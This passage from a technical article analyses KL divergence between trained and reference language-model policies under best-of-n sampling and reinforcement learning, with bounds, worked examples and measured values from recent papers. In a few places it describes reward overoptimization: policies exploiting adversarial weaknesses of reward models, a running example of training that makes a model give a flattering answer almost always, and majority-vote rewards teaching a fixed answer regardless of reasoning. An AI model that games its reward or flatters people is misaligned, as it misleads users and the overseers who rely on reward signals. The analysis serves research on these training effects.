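H₂ alone doesn't determine how far the formula is from the true KL. Suppose a model refuses a request with the same sentence 5% of the time and otherwise writes long answers that never repeat. The refusals alone keep H₂ at or below 6 nats, so at n = 64 the guaranteed bound on the error is at least 20 nats, which is too loose to be useful. The actual error depends on where the reward model ranks the refusal. If the refusal ranks first, the true KL is 2.84 nats at n = 64 and 3.00 at n = 1,000, while the formula gives 3.17 and 5.91.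 If it ranks in the middle or at the bottom, best-of-64 sampling almost never returns it, and the formula is practically exact.

The bound is also far too loose when outputs are equally likely. With 10,000 such outputs and n = 1,000, it allows an error of 200 nats, but the actual error is below 0.001 nats. Repeats low in the ranking don't matter, and neither do a few repeats spread over many outputs.

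A more direct check is to multiply n by the reference probability of the output that best-of-n sampling selected. Beirami and colleagues summarize their results in these terms: the formula is close when the product is far below one, and may be badly wrong when it is far above one. They also propose an estimate of the KL that uses this probability, written ε:

(1−ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] · log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

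The estimate assumes that the selected output is the highest-ranked one possible and that samples ranked below it never repeat. It never exceeds the formula. When ε is the probability of the true highest-scoring output, the estimate is a proven upper bound on the KL. When ε is instead the probability of the selected output, which can be observed, the estimate's average is conjectured to be an upper bound. This has not been proved, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests produced no counterexample.

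Ties have the same effect as repeats. Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers to a mathematics problem and 0 to all others. The answers may be long and all different, but once the samples include a correct one, best-of-n sampling returns a random correct answer. If the reference policy solves the problem 20% of the time, the KL can't exceed log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats. Mroueh's version of the bound covers this case because it allows ties. A high H₂ therefore guarantees accuracy only when the reward also distinguishes between the outputs.

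### Selecting blocks and softening the choice

When best-of-n selects among whole outputs, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. In blockwise best-of-n sampling, the model instead writes n versions of the next block of tokens, keeps the one with the highest reward, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of this method is at most the formula's value for n, multiplied by the average number of blocks in an output.

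If blocks rarely repeat, the KL should come close to that product. With n = 64 and an answer of ten blocks, the bound is 31.7 nats, for about the same number of generated tokens as 64 full answers. Ordinary best-of-n sampling would need more than 10¹⁴ answers to reach that KL. But the blockwise method requires a reward model that can judge unfinished answers. The best-of-n curves of Gao and colleagues may not describe it, because they come from selection among finished answers.

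Soft best-of-n sampling can also reduce the KL for a given n. It draws n outputs and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βr), where r is the proxy reward and β sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. For rewards between 0 and R, the paper gives a KL bound of log(n / (1 + (n−1)·exp(−βR))). This bound approaches βR as n grows, so with βR = 5 the KL stays below 5 nats for any number of samples.

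### What the correction does to gold-reward curves

The correction doesn't change any measured gold reward, but it moves each point left, towards lower KL. The shift could be large for a mixed set of prompts. If 30% of prompts have short answers whose KL levels off at 0.5 nats and the rest follow the formula, the average KL at n = 60,000 is 7.2 nats instead of 10.0, and d is 2.7 instead of 3.2. Gao and colleagues used a broad range of instructions, and a short answer to their riddle, such as "A sponge", probably appeared many times among 30,000 samples. Some of their prompts had therefore probably passed the point where the formula fails.

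Beirami and colleagues describe published trade-offs between reward and KL as conservative, because best-of-n sampling achieves its gains at a lower KL than the formula gives. In their two-output example, the best-of-n policy's win rate against the reference approaches 75% at a KL of 0.69 nats, with ties counted as half a win. For the same win rate, the formula gives a KL that keeps rising as n grows.

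The published KL axis is conservative for quantities that keep rising with n, such as proxy reward or this win rate, but not for gold reward past its peak. Using the true KL moves the gold reward curve to the left, so the decline begins at a lower KL than the published axis shows, and at a given true KL the policy may already have lost more gold reward than the published curve suggests.

Forecasts for best-of-n sampling itself remain valid after the correction. The formula rises steadily with n, so a curve fitted against it can be rewritten as a curve in the number of samples. The successful prediction from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 therefore holds whatever the true KL was. The correction matters when someone applies a KL value from best-of-n sampling to another method. The true KL of best-of-n sampling is at or below the value that Gao and colleagues plotted, so the gap between it and the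 much higher KL of reinforcement learning is at least as large as their charts show.

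## What is the largest KL that any policy can reach?

For a given prompt, a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most the surprisal of the reference policy's least likely output. For a 200-token answer, this limit is in the thousands of nats, far more than best-of-n sampling can reach. A policy that collapses onto one ordinary answer reaches only roughly 40 to 280 nats, depending on the reference and the task.

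### Proof of the ceiling

Because KL is cross-entropy minus policy entropy, and policy entropy is never negative, KL is at most the cross-entropy. That is an average of surprisals, and an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. Therefore

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ log(1/π₀(y)) for the output y that is least likely under the reference.

To reach this ceiling, a policy must have zero entropy, which makes it deterministic, and its one output must be the reference's least likely one. For a deterministic policy that always gives the output y*, the sum that defines KL has a single term, and

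KL = log(1/π₀(y*)).

Suppose an output has at most T tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, and the reference never gives any token a probability below p_min. Every output then has a probability of at least p_min^T, so no policy's KL from the reference can exceed T · log(1/p_min). The largest reachable KL is lower than this bound unless the reference gives some T-token output a probability of exactly p_min at every token.

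The ceiling for outputs of T tokens is at least T · log V, where V is the vocabulary size. At each step, the probabilities of all V tokens sum to one, so the least likely token has a probability of at most 1/V. Choosing that token at every step gives an output with a surprisal of at least T · log V. Avoiding the end-of-sequence token, so that the output doesn't stop early, makes no noticeable difference. *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team's report on a family of open models from Google DeepMind, lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, which puts the ceiling for 200 tokens at 2,490 nats or more. The ceiling is exactly T · log V if the reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random, and higher otherwise.

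### Why optimization tends towards a single output

Deterministic policies matter because reward maximization leads to them. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the fact that a policy's expected reward is an average over its outputs. If one output has a higher reward than all the others, moving probability to it from any other output raises the average, so the optimal policy always gives that output.

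Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and errors in the reward. Even with a perfect reward and training that tried all possible texts equally often, the optimum would be a single text. They cite earlier work in which reward maximization made outputs less fluent and less varied in tasks such as translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They acknowledge that someone who asks for a translation may want only the best one, but argue that a full distribution has other uses, such as showing how uncertain the model is.

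Without a KL penalty, the KL at the optimum is therefore the surprisal of the best output, which is also the limit that best-of-n sampling approaches as n grows. If training settles on a different output, the KL is that output's surprisal. A network with finite token scores can't become exactly deterministic, but its KL can come close to this value. For example, a policy that gives an output with a surprisal of 140 nats 99% of the time has a KL of at least 138.5 nats.

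With a KL penalty of weight λ and a reward r, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), so every output that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. The reference policy has zero KL and incurs no penalty. The best policy must score at least as well after subtracting its penalty, so λ times its KL can't exceed its gain in expected reward over the reference. With rewards between 0 and 10 and λ = 0.1, the KL is at most 100 nats, however long the answers are. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero, so this tighter limit does not apply to their reinforcement learning curves.

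### Three end points for a 200-token answer

Suppose, for illustration, that the reference policy always generates 200 tokens, averages 0.7 nats of entropy per token, and never assigns a token a probability below e⁻³⁰.

If training settles on an answer that the reference might well have written, the KL is about 200 × 0.7 = 140 nats. This is the average surprisal of the reference's own outputs, and single long outputs tend to be fairly close to it. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give a short proof of a related result, that as an output grows longer, its surprisal per token converges to the average of the next-token entropies along that output. At each step, the difference between the token's surprisal and the entropy is zero on average, whatever came before, so the differences partly cancel and their typical total grows only with the square root of the length.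 If the typical difference is 1 nat per token, the typical total over 200 tokens is about 14 nats.

The entropies along the way can still differ between outputs, so an answer that reaches contexts where the next token is less predictable has a higher surprisal. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats all long outputs of the same length as having roughly equal surprisal. This approximation has some empirical support, but the theorem does not imply it.

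A KL of 140 nats means that the reference gives this exact answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹. The probability is this low even though the answer is ordinary, because any particular wording of 200 tokens is rare.

If training settles on the reference's most likely output, the KL is at most 140 nats, because the lowest surprisal can't exceed the average, and it may be far lower. Suppose the reference gives its most likely token a probability of 0.8 at every step and divides the rest among about three others, for an entropy of roughly 0.7 nats per step. The output made up of the most likely token at every step then has a surprisal of 45 nats.

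If training settles on the least likely string, which would look like noise to a person, the KL could be as high as 200 × 30 = 6,000 nats.

Which output scores highest depends on the reward model. Yang and colleagues use the exponential of the entropy as the effective number of outputs a model can write, which is e¹⁴⁰ here. The vocabulary of *Gemma 2* allows about e²⁴⁹⁰ strings of 200 tokens. Ordinary answers are a tiny share of these, and reward models are trained almost entirely on ordinary answers, so the highest-scoring string may be nonsense. Korbak and colleagues note that reward models are vulnerable to adversarial examples and that policies can learn to exploit them. But reinforcement learning only learns from outputs that the current policy writes. To reach a high-scoring string of noise, a run would need a path of intermediate outputs with rising rewards, and it might settle on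 an ordinary answer first.

### Measured entropies

An entropy of 0.7 nats per token is realistic for some tasks and too high for others. Yang and colleagues report a branching factor, whose logarithm is the average entropy per token. They measured it for story writing at several stages of one publicly released training pipeline, and for six models based on Llama, Meta's open model family, on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Multiplying by 200 gives the KL for collapse onto a typical output of that length:

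| Reference and task | Entropy in nats per token | Typical 200-token output, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, stories | 1.40 | 280 |
| After training on example answers, stories | 0.85 | 171 |
| After further training on preferences, stories | 0.77 | 155 |
| Six Llama-based models, exam questions | 0.21–0.30 | 41–60 |

The second row most closely matches the experiments of Gao and colleagues, whose reference was a model trained to imitate human answers. The values for exam questions are low partly because Yang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 1 for the stories. All four rows understate the entropy of the full distribution because the measurements left out the least likely tokens at each step.

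In reasoning text, most of the entropy comes from a minority of tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About 51% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% were above 0.672. For the overall average to be 0.7, the top fifth would need to average about 2.5 nats, so the true average is probably well below 0.7.

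Where the entropy is below 0.01 nats, the model gives its most likely token a probability of at least 99%, so any other token has a surprisal of at least 4.6 nats. An answer with fifty such unlikely tokens has a surprisal of at least 230 nats, even if every other token is completely predictable. A reward model that gives high scores to odd spellings or unusual formatting could therefore raise the end point well above that of a typical answer, even when the text still makes sense.

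### Measured and guaranteed token probabilities

We can estimate p_min from logits, the raw scores that a network gives to each possible next token. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. *Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the logits of the 8-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. Most of the logits followed a bell curve, with the top token's logit about ten standard deviations above the mean. The paper gives 1.9 as a typical standard deviation, which places an average token about 19 nats below the top one. If the bell curve holds to its edge, the lowest of roughly 128,000 logits would be about 27 nats below the top. So the assumed e⁻³⁰ is realistic for a single step, although the gap varies a good deal as the model writes.

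At 19 nats per token, a fixed string of 200 random tokens has a surprisal of about 3,800 nats under the reference policy. A policy that always generates this string has zero entropy, so its KL is also about 3,800 nats. A policy that generates 200 new random tokens each time has the same average surprisal, but its entropy is 200 × log 128,000, or about 2,350 nats, so its KL is only about 1,450 nats. Both policies write gibberish, and the first has a higher KL only because it repeats the same string.

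These single-step figures probably overstate the KL from a long string of nonsense. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens, the next-token entropy jumped, then fell again as the model generated its own text. After 100 tokens of noise, the reference's next-token distribution is more spread out, so it is likely to assign a higher probability to a further token of noise.

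Some models have a guaranteed p_min because their architecture limits the logits. *Gemma 2* caps every final logit between −30 and 30. A token's probability is lowest when its logit is −30 and all the others are 30. With a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, its surprisal is then 60 + log 256,128, or 72.5 nats. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, describes a similar cap with a range of 0 to 23, which the developers added to make training more stable. For a vocabulary of between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, the maximum surprisal under this cap is between 33 and 36 nats.

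| Basis for the least likely token | Nats per token | Ceiling for 200 tokens, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of *Gemma 2*, if all tokens were equally likely | 12.5 | 2,490 |
| Logits of Llama 3, with the bell curve extended to its edge | 27 | 5,500 |
| Illustrative p_min of e⁻³⁰ | 30 | 6,000 |
| Logit cap of *Limite 1B* | 33–36 | 6,700–7,100 |
| Logit cap of *Gemma 2* | 72.5 | 14,500 |

Lowering the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens even less likely, which raises the KL ceiling. A temperature of 0.7, for example, divides every logit by 0.7 and stretches the 60-nat logit range in *Gemma 2* to 86 nats. Lowering the temperature also reduces the reference's entropy, so a policy that collapses onto a typical output reaches a smaller KL.

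### When several outputs tie for best

When a program gives every correct solution to a mathematics problem the same reward, the argument for collapse shows only that the optimal policy always gives a correct solution. It may give the same solution every time or thousands of different ones.

Let s be the total probability that the reference gives to the tied outputs. For any policy that produces only those outputs,

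KL = log(1/s) + the KL from the reference restricted to the tied outputs,

where the restricted reference keeps the original proportions and rescales them to add up to one. The lowest possible KL is log(1/s), for a policy that matches those proportions. The highest is the surprisal of the rarest tied output. If the reference solves the problem 20% of the time, the 1.61 nats that best-of-n sampling can't exceed are therefore the lowest KL an optimal policy can have. If the policy has collapsed onto one typical correct solution of 200 tokens, its KL is about 140 nats in the illustrative example, and an oddly written solution would raise it further. All these policies earn the same reward, so knowing that a run has maximized its reward says very little about its KL.

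A KL penalty, however small its weight, breaks the tie because the optimal policy then keeps the reference's relative probabilities among outputs with equal reward. The KL of this policy approaches log(1/s) as the weight approaches zero. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. The natural target removes every text with a curse word and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. If the reference curses in 2% of its outputs, this target has a KL of 0.02 nats.

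Without a penalty, the reinforcement learning objective doesn't reward a policy for either keeping many correct solutions or dropping them. How much entropy the policy loses therefore depends on the training algorithm and on chance, and has to be measured in real runs.

### When the ceiling is infinite

The ceiling is finite only if the reference gives every output some probability, and common sampling methods violate this condition. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Tang and colleagues propose keeping the tokens whose logits are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. All three methods give every other token zero probability and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep.

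If the reference is the truncated model, any policy that can produce a removed token has an infinite KL, no matter how rarely it does so. Suppose a policy does something in one answer out of a million that the full reference would do with probability e⁻³⁰. This adds about 0.00002 nats to the KL from the full reference, but if truncation had ruled the behaviour out, the KL from the truncated reference would be infinite. The infinity comes from the sampling settings, and the policy may have barely changed.

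Policies that use only the surviving tokens still have a finite maximum KL, which can be fairly low under top-p sampling. With p = 0.9, the tokens ranked above the last one kept have a total probability below 0.9, so the last one kept and all those below it total more than 0.1. The last one kept is the most likely of that group, so its probability is above 0.1/V, where V is the vocabulary size. With the vocabulary of *Gemma 2*, that limits the surprisal to 14.8 nats per token, or about 2,950 nats for 200 tokens, compared with 14,500 for the full distribution.

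Rounding can also create zeros. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit half-precision format is about e⁻¹⁶·⁶, so a program that stores a probability of e⁻³⁰ in that format stores zero. The 32-bit format goes down to about e⁻¹⁰³, which is enough for a single token but not for a whole output, since even the typical 200-token answer in the example has a probability of e⁻¹⁴⁰. Programs can avoid the problem by computing log-probabilities directly from the logits and adding them up, because −30 and −140 are easy to store.

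For their convergence proof, Yang and colleagues assume that limited precision keeps the surprisal of any token below some constant, such as 32 or 64. The KL ceiling for 200 tokens would then be 6,400 or 12,800 nats. This holds only if the computation never rounds a small probability down to zero, because there is no ceiling if it does.

A finite ceiling on KL also requires a maximum output length. Without one, there are infinitely many possible outputs whose probabilities sum to one, so some must have arbitrarily small probabilities. Suppose a reference policy writes "ha" at least once and stops after each "ha" with probability one half. A policy that always writes exactly n of them has a KL of n · log 2, which is 693 nats for n = 1,000 and grows without limit as n increases. Real systems have a maximum length, so their ceiling is finite, but it rises with that length.

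### Averages over prompts

When KL is averaged over prompts, its ceiling is the average of the ceilings for the individual prompts. If half the prompts have a stock answer with a surprisal of 0.22 nats and the other half lead to typical 200-token answers at 140 nats, a completely collapsed policy has an average KL of about 70 nats. Most of that comes from the prompts with long answers, so an average of 35 nats could mean that the policy has collapsed completely on half of those prompts or reached half the ceiling on all of them.

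## How much KL do reinforcement learning runs accumulate?

Reinforcement learning can accumulate far more KL than best-of-n sampling, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. For recent runs, researchers report values between about 0.0002 and 0.17, probably in nats per token. Over an 8,000-token answer, 0.0002 nats per token would add up to less than 2 nats, and 0.17 to about 1,400.

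### Why small updates add up

Best-of-n sampling draws all its outputs from the reference policy, so it never makes an output more than n times as probable as it was under that policy. In reinforcement learning, the changes from successive steps multiply. If each step makes the same answer 1% more probable, 1,000 steps make it about 21,000 times as probable, and 2,000 steps about 440 million times.

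Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL behaves like a squared distance, so we would expect this growth if every step moved the policy by about the same amount in about the same direction. If one step raises d, the square root of the KL, from zero to ε, then k such steps raise d to kε and the KL to k²ε². Steps in unrelated directions would partly cancel, and the KL would grow only in proportion to k.

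In a simple model, many small updates add up to a large KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose proxy rewards under the reference are normally distributed with a variance of one, and each step multiplies every output's probability by exp(0.01r), where r is its reward, and then rescales. The first step adds only 0.00005 nats. After 1,000 steps, the factors have combined into exp(10r), and the KL is 10²/2 = 50 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10²² samples per prompt to reach the same KL.

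The KL depends on more than the number of steps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than the one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. They plot these KL values but don't list them.

### Why the growth has to slow down

Quadratic growth would soon reach the limits derived earlier. A run with 10 nats after 1,000 steps would reach 140 nats, the surprisal of a typical 200-token answer in the earlier illustration, after about 3,700 steps, and the illustrative ceiling of 6,000 nats after about 24,500. KL can't grow past the ceiling, and its growth should slow well before that if the policy settles on an ordinary answer.

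The slowdown comes from the softmax function, which language models use to compute probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. In the earlier example with two answers about the sky, if the reward is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, the average reward equals p, the probability of the flattering answer. It rises at a rate of p(1−p) as that answer's logit increases, and falls at the same rate as the other logit increases. Training that follows this gradient widens the gap between the logits at a rate of 2p(1−p), so p grows at a rate of 2p²(1−p)².

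When p is close to one, the remaining probability q = 1−p therefore shrinks at a rate of about 2q². After a long training time t, q is about 1/(2t), so each halving of q takes twice as long as the one before. One unit of time in the table is the time the model takes to go from 10% to 50% flattery.

| Training time | Probability of the flattering answer | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
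| 1 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.76 |
| 9 | 99% | 2.22 |
| 77 | 99.9% | 2.29 |

The KL rises faster in the second unit of time than in the first, then almost stops, just below its limit of 2.30 nats.

*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites Shen's more general result that, without entropy control, the norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy entropy. When the policy flatters 99.9% of the time, its entropy is 0.008 nats, so little gradient remains.

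Sampling slows training further. Most of the recent runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several outputs for the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable. A group whose outputs are all correct or all wrong contributes no gradient (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). With 16 outputs per prompt and a success rate of 99.9%, all outputs are correct in 98% of groups.

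Real runs may slow down less than the table suggests. Gao and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which is insensitive to the scale of the loss, so its steps need not shrink as fast as the gradient.

### Measured values

Most recent measurements come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually to a mathematics or coding problem. In *ProFit* (2026), the KL reached about 0.17 by the end of training when reinforcement learning began directly from a base model, but stayed below 0.05 when the model was first trained on example solutions with either ProFit or a similar method called DFT.

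These values are more naturally read as averages per token, since they can hardly be values per output. By Pinsker's inequality, if two policies have a KL of K nats per output, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2), which is 16 percentage points for K = 0.05. A shift of that size can lengthen the average answer by at most 16% of the maximum length. The ProFit run's average answer grew from about 1,400 tokens to over 8,000. If the reference is the model from which this run started, a KL of 0.05 per output would require a maximum length of more than 40,000 tokens.

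*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports on looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the KL was 0.013 over the first 20 steps and 0.084 over the last 20. In a run on the harder MATH problems, it reached only 0.003, and the policy barely changed. In four other runs with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it stayed near 0.0002. The learning rate can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

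For two other models, one can calculate a lower limit on the KL per output. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, trained base models for 300 steps with GRPO and no KL penalty. Training made certain opening words much more common. The probability that Olmo-3-7B began with a paragraph break and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B began with "Alright," rose from 0.04 to 0.58. Sorting outputs into those with and without the opening can't increase the KL, so the KL per output is at least

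0.65 · log(0.65/0.14) + 0.35 · log(0.35/0.86) = 0.68 nats

for Olmo, and 1.20 nats for Qwen by the same calculation.

The true values are higher, but it is hard to say by how much. Wang and colleagues also measured the KL at each token position on answers to competition problems, and found that it was largest at the first two tokens and small afterwards. But even 0.001 nats at each of 4,000 later tokens would add 4 nats, several times the minimum from the opening.

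The table converts each figure as far as its output length allows. A dash means that the KL value comes without that detail.

| Run | Reported KL | Output length in tokens | KL penalty | Steps | Nats per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProFit*, from the base model | about 0.17, probably per token | shorter than in the next row | – | – | up to about 1,400 |
| *ProFit*, after its own fine-tuning | below 0.05, probably per token | over 8,000 at the end | – | – | up to about 400 |
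| *Closing the Loop*, GSM8K | 0.084, probably per token | – | – | – | 8.4 per 100 tokens |
| *Closing the Loop*, MATH | 0.003, probably per token | – | – | – | 0.3 per 100 tokens |
| *Closing the Loop*, low learning rate | 0.0002, probably per token | – | – | 94–421 | 0.02 per 100 tokens |
| Wang and colleagues, Olmo-3-7B | derived from the opening words | up to 4,096 in training | none | 300 | at least 0.68 |
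| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | derived from the opening words | up to 4,096 in training | none | 300 | at least 1.20 |

The top figure of 1,400 nats is large. It corresponds to a KL of 0.17 nats per token, not far below the 0.21 to 0.30 that complete collapse onto one typical answer would take on the exam questions of Yang and colleagues. Base models usually have more entropy to lose, however, and the conversion to 1,400 nats is reliable only if *ProFit* pools all tokens before averaging.

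Measuring the KL per output directly would avoid this problem but would be noisier. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) points out that the variance of an output's log ratio grows with the output's length. If the log ratios of single tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum over 8,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 27 nats, and the average over 256 answers has a standard error of about 1.7 nats. That is precise enough to measure a KL of 400 nats, but not a KL of one nat.

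### What a KL penalty guarantees

With a penalty, training maximizes the average proxy reward minus λ times the KL, where λ is the penalty coefficient. The earlier bound for the best policy holds for any trained policy that does at least as well as the reference on this objective, because the reference itself incurs no penalty:

KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ (gain in average proxy reward) / λ.

The best policy usually stays well below the limit. When rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy's gain is σ²/λ and its KL is σ²/(2λ²), which is half the bound.

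For verifiable rewards, the bound is often too loose to matter. Several recipes use λ = 0.001, so if accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, the bound is 0.4/0.001 = 400 nats per output. If the penalty applies to the mean KL per token instead of the sum, the bound is 400 nats per token, more than five times the largest surprisal that the logit cap of *Gemma 2* permits.

The optimum of the penalized objective has a much lower KL, at most the 1.61 nats derived earlier for a reference policy that succeeds 20% of the time. In a run that had accumulated 100 nats, the penalty would subtract 0.1 from the reward, almost all of it for changes that don't make answers correct more often. A weak penalty therefore mainly discourages drift that doesn't increase the reward.

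Training can also end at a policy to which the bound doesn't apply. GRPO usually estimates the KL penalty at each token with k3 and differentiates that estimate. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the resulting gradient is biased for the penalized objective and reduces KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Anyone relying on the bound should check its condition by subtracting λ times the measured KL from the trained policy's reward and comparing the result with the reference's reward.

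A KL penalty doesn't prevent damage that requires little KL. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) examines training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Each token that departs from the reference adds to the penalty, but only the final answer affects the reward. The policy can therefore raise the reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the few tokens of the final answer, so it may learn to give one popular answer regardless of its reasoning.

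In the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At higher penalty coefficients, the KL levelled off during training. Policies trained with and without a penalty had about the same gold reward at the same KL, but the penalized ones had a higher proxy reward. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on the training settings.

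### Clipping, early stopping and on-policy samples

PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its probability under the recent policy that generated the training samples. With the usual clipping threshold of 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. Clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move from the reference, because each new round of samples comes from the updated policy. If a token's probability rises by 20% in each round, it goes from one in a million to nearly 1 in 76 rounds, and the token's log ratio to the reference is then almost 14 nats.

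Gao and colleagues report that PPO's implicit penalty on moving away from the recent policy makes the KL from the starting policy grow much more slowly. This penalty also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they don't know why. Stopping early is a simpler and more predictable way to limit the KL. While the KL grows quadratically with the number of steps, a run stopped halfway has a quarter of the KL it would have reached.

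Learning from the policy's own outputs also seems to keep the KL low. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with GRPO and no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, this moved the model less than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of answers. To find out why, they tried two further methods on the science questions. One learned only from the model's own correct answers and behaved like GRPO. The other learned from both correct and incorrect answers, all taken from other sources, and behaved like supervised fine-tuning. So the source of the examples mattered, rather than the use of incorrect answers. The table above omits their KL values because their main measure puts the reference policy first in the divergence.

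Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training with a binary reward converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL. For a reference that succeeds 20% of the time, that KL is the 1.61 nats from before. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes instead that, without a KL term, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

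The two results probably differ because they model a training step differently. The proof in *RL's Razor* assumes that each step fits the policy almost perfectly to its own correct outputs, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In an ordinary softmax gradient step, a correct output's logit rises in proportion to the output's current probability, so the more common of two correct solutions becomes even more likely relative to the other. Suppose the reference gives one correct solution with probability 0.15 and another with probability 0.05. A policy that gives only these solutions, in the same proportion, has a KL of 1.61 nats. A policy that always gives the common solution has a KL of 1.90, and one that always gives the rare solution has a KL of 3.00. Both theories therefore predict a KL near the low end of what a perfect score permits. *RL's Razor* acknowledges that neural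 networks don't satisfy its conditions exactly, and a real run can also change the policy in ways unrelated to the reward.

### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *GMTS* (2026) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that removes the penalty, discards groups in which all outputs are right or all are wrong, and raises the upper clipping threshold. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It reports that the Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo recipes also omit the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it and also report substantial improvements.

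The main argument for dropping the KL penalty is that it slows learning. According to the survey, Open-Reasoner-Zero found that the penalty held back the growth of response length, and Skywork-OR1 found that it quickly pulled the KL towards zero, after which accuracy on competition problems improved little. *Kevin* (2025), on a model that writes code for graphics processors, reports that reward levelled off with a penalty coefficient of only 0.001. Its developers had tried the penalty to stop nonsensical, repetitive outputs, and switched to limiting the size of the gradient.

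*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when rewards came only at the end of an episode, with errors increasing during training. This supports using a KL penalty to stabilize training. It provides no evidence about distance from a fixed reference, because the models were trained from scratch and the penalty measured divergence from the recent policy that generated the samples.

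A penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety either. Researchers often measure variety by pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same as without the penalty but made pass@128 much lower. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that pass@k declined with GRPO without a penalty, with DAPO, and with the standard penalty. The trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training.

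Li and colleagues blame the standard penalty for driving the policy towards a single solution. But the exact optimum of the penalized objective keeps all correct solutions in the reference's proportions, so the narrowing must come at least partly from how training approaches that optimum. Their alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence with the reference as the first argument, preserved several styles of solution. That penalty is large when the policy stops doing something the reference often does.

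Without a KL penalty, the KL is no longer bounded by the reward gain divided by λ, but it can still be low. Wang and colleagues trained without a penalty, and after the opening words their trained models still assigned nearly the same next-token probabilities as the base models.

### Entropy collapse

In long RLVR runs, policy entropy can fall to almost zero, sometimes early in training. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this to clipping. With a clipping threshold of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.8 to 0.96 before its gradient stops, but a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012. Clipping therefore allows larger increases for likely tokens, which narrow the distribution, than for unlikely tokens, which spread it out. DAPO raises the upper threshold so that the probability of rare tokens can increase further. Chen and colleagues use a larger threshold for unlikely tokens and a smaller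 one for likely tokens. Entropy then rose steadily in their experiments.

A policy can have low entropy without having high KL. One that always gives the plain answer about the sky has zero entropy, as does one that always flatters, but its KL is only 0.105 nats instead of 2.303. KL is cross-entropy minus policy entropy, so it equals the entropy lost only if the reference assigns the policy's outputs the same log-probability, on average, as it assigns its own. KL is smaller than the entropy lost if the policy collapses onto outputs that are common under the reference, and larger if it collapses onto rare ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* predicts collapse onto common strategies, so the drop in entropy may well overstate the KL in such runs.

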